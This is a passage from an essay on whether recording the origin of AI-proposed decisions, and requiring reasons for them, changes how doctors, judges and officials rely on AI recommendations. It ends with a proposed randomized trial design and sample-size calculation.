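Experience in Kentucky suggests that requiring people to give reasons has little effect if a couple of words will do. Under a 2011 law, judges had to consider a risk score when they set bail, and release without a cash payment became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. A judge who departed from the default had to give a reason, but "flight risk" was enough. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges departed from the default more often than they followed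 it. The judges had strong views of their own and long experience of setting bail, unlike people paid a small fee to check emissions tables.

British immigration officials face a similar one-sided rule. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend action on individual cases. According to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024, officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation.

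Nobody can tell from the Home Office's rule alone whether it makes officials accept more recommendations. To find out, the Home Office could require reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations in some offices, then compare acceptance rates there with those elsewhere.

### Recommendations as cover

A provenance record could also make operators more willing to follow the system. If the ceftriaxone harms Lind's patient, she can point to the entry showing that the system proposed it. If she overrides the system and is wrong, the record shows that she rejected good advice.

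If a bail judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the mistake may be on the news the next day, but nobody can prove that a person the judge detained would have been harmless. A recommendation to release makes the public kind of mistake less damaging to the judge, who can say that the official system recommended it. Almog cites research by Albright (2024) suggesting that recommendations give judges this "reputational cover".

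Albright's study also concerned Kentucky, and its findings are compatible with Stevenson's because judges could reject most of the recommendations to release people and still release some defendants whom they would otherwise have detained. Cover may free a judge to make a sensible decision that the public would punish, but it becomes harmful when the recommendation is wrong and the judge suspects so but feels safer following it.

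In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that decision support systems, particularly in the military, may weaken users' sense of moral responsibility. An officer who feels that Maven chose the target may check it less carefully, even if she isn't thinking about how to defend herself later.

Wanting protection from blame could therefore lead an operator to accept the AI's advice, while fear of embarrassment could lead the same operator to reject it. The workers in Almog's study feared that an evaluator would think less of them for following the AI. A radiologist may be more afraid that a jury will blame her for rejecting the AI's advice, as Bernstein's mock jurors tended to. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave little protection in those experiments, so operators may overestimate how protected they are. But their behaviour depends on the protection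 they expect, even if a court would later give them less.

### Showing where an option came from

Operators could also use the record themselves before they decide. A consultant about to sign a plan might assess it differently if the screen showed "proposed by AI, accepted by Dr Lind" instead of only Lind's name.

Researchers have mostly studied the related question of whether people rely on an AI's answer differently when they can see the evidence behind it. *PaperTrail (2026)* tested an interface that linked the claims in an AI's answers about academic research to the evidence for them. The interface made people trust the answers less but did not change how much they relied on them. The study attributes the unchanged reliance mainly to the time and effort of checking and to people's habits. Participants used the interface for only one session, so they may not have had time to act on their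 doubts.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks (2026)* describes an earlier, more encouraging experiment in which explanations made people trust an AI's suggestions more whether or not they were correct, while sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. A real source gives people something to check, but an AI can also invent sources, and a record that stored an invented one would make the proposal look better supported than it was.

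Neither study showed people whether a human or a machine had first suggested an option, so the consultant's case is untested. It may be the case where the record is most useful. To decide whether to do her own check, she would want to know whether a colleague had reached the diagnosis independently or had only agreed with the software.

### Better judgement or just more caution?

The clearest effect of reviewing people's AI use is on how many proposals they accept. In both of Almog's experiments, it reduced switching by four to seven percentage points, depending on which rounds are counted. That is a small change for one decision, but the same effect in a hospital that makes 10,000 decisions a day would change several hundred of them. People did not become more selective about which proposals they accepted, and accepting fewer made them less accurate because the AI was much better at the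 task than they were. With a worse AI, the same caution might have helped.

Requiring reasons had a larger effect. The share of flawed suggestions that students accepted was 24 percentage points lower, and they accepted no fewer sound ones. This is the clearest evidence here that requiring reasons helps people tell sound suggestions from flawed ones, but it comes from a single classroom exercise with an unusually high rate of errors. Requiring extra work only for overrides seems to make people accept the machine's suggestions more often without making them more accurate. Accountability alone has reduced errors among students, but the evidence that it changes what professionals do is weak.

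Current evidence gives hospitals some reason to ask doctors for short explanations of a sample of acceptances as well as overrides, and to keep individual switch rates out of performance reviews. It gives them much less reason to expect that simply storing a record of who originated each decision would make doctors more careful.

### How to test a provenance record

A trial could start with simulated patients, so that wrong proposals wouldn't hurt anyone. Doctors would diagnose the same written cases with the same AI, and the researchers would randomly assign each doctor to one of five groups:

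| Group | Initial judgement recorded? | Who will read the doctor's record | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | No | Researchers only | None |
| Private record | Yes | Researchers only | None |
| Reviewed record | Yes | Researchers and the doctor's supervisor | None |
| Reasons for every decision | Yes | Researchers only | For acceptances and overrides |
| Reasons for overrides | Yes | Researchers only | For overrides only |

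The groups in each comparison differ in one way. Comparing the ordinary log with the private record would show whether asking for an initial judgement affects the final answer. The researchers could compare the private record with each of the last three groups to measure the effects of a supervisor's review, two-sided reasons and one-sided reasons. Every group would know that the researchers were collecting data, because hiding this would require deception, so the trial would probably underestimate the effect of being recorded at all.

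Researchers should mainly measure how often doctors switch to the AI's answer when it is wrong and when it is right. If a supervisor's review reduces both rates equally, it has made doctors more cautious, but if it reduces only switches to wrong answers, it has improved their judgement. Researchers should also compare total accuracy and time per case, since a small improvement might not justify doubling a doctor's workload.

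The trial would need several hundred doctors. Suppose doctors in the private-record group accept 60% of the wrong proposals that contradict their initial judgement, as Lind did, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 50%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change, each group needs about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384 decisions

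That formula assumes that decisions are independent, but one doctor's decisions tend to resemble one another. If each doctor makes ten decisions, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the number of decisions needed rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 730 decisions from 73 doctors, or 365 doctors in all. Detecting a change as small as those in Almog's experiments would take several times as many.

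A doctor would have to see more than ten wrong proposals to contribute ten such decisions, because she would sometimes make the AI's mistake on her own. If she disagreed at first with two thirds of the wrong proposals, she would need to see 15. If one proposal in six were wrong, she would have to review 90 cases, which would take four and a half hours at three minutes each. The researchers could spread the cases over several weeks, which would also show whether the written reasons deteriorated into "looks fine".

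A second stage would have to run on real wards, because doctors may behave differently when a patient, a queue and a possible lawsuit are involved. A hospital could randomly choose which wards get the new record first and follow them for at least a year. The antibiotic trial lasted 18 months and still had to continue after the prompts stopped to show how quickly the benefit faded.

Testing the consultants would take a separate, much cheaper experiment. Each would review junior doctors' treatment plans, some of which contained errors. The screen would randomly label each plan as the junior doctor's own or as an AI proposal that the junior had accepted, or it would give no origin. If consultants caught more errors in plans labelled as the AI's, the hospital would have a good reason to show them the record before they signed.
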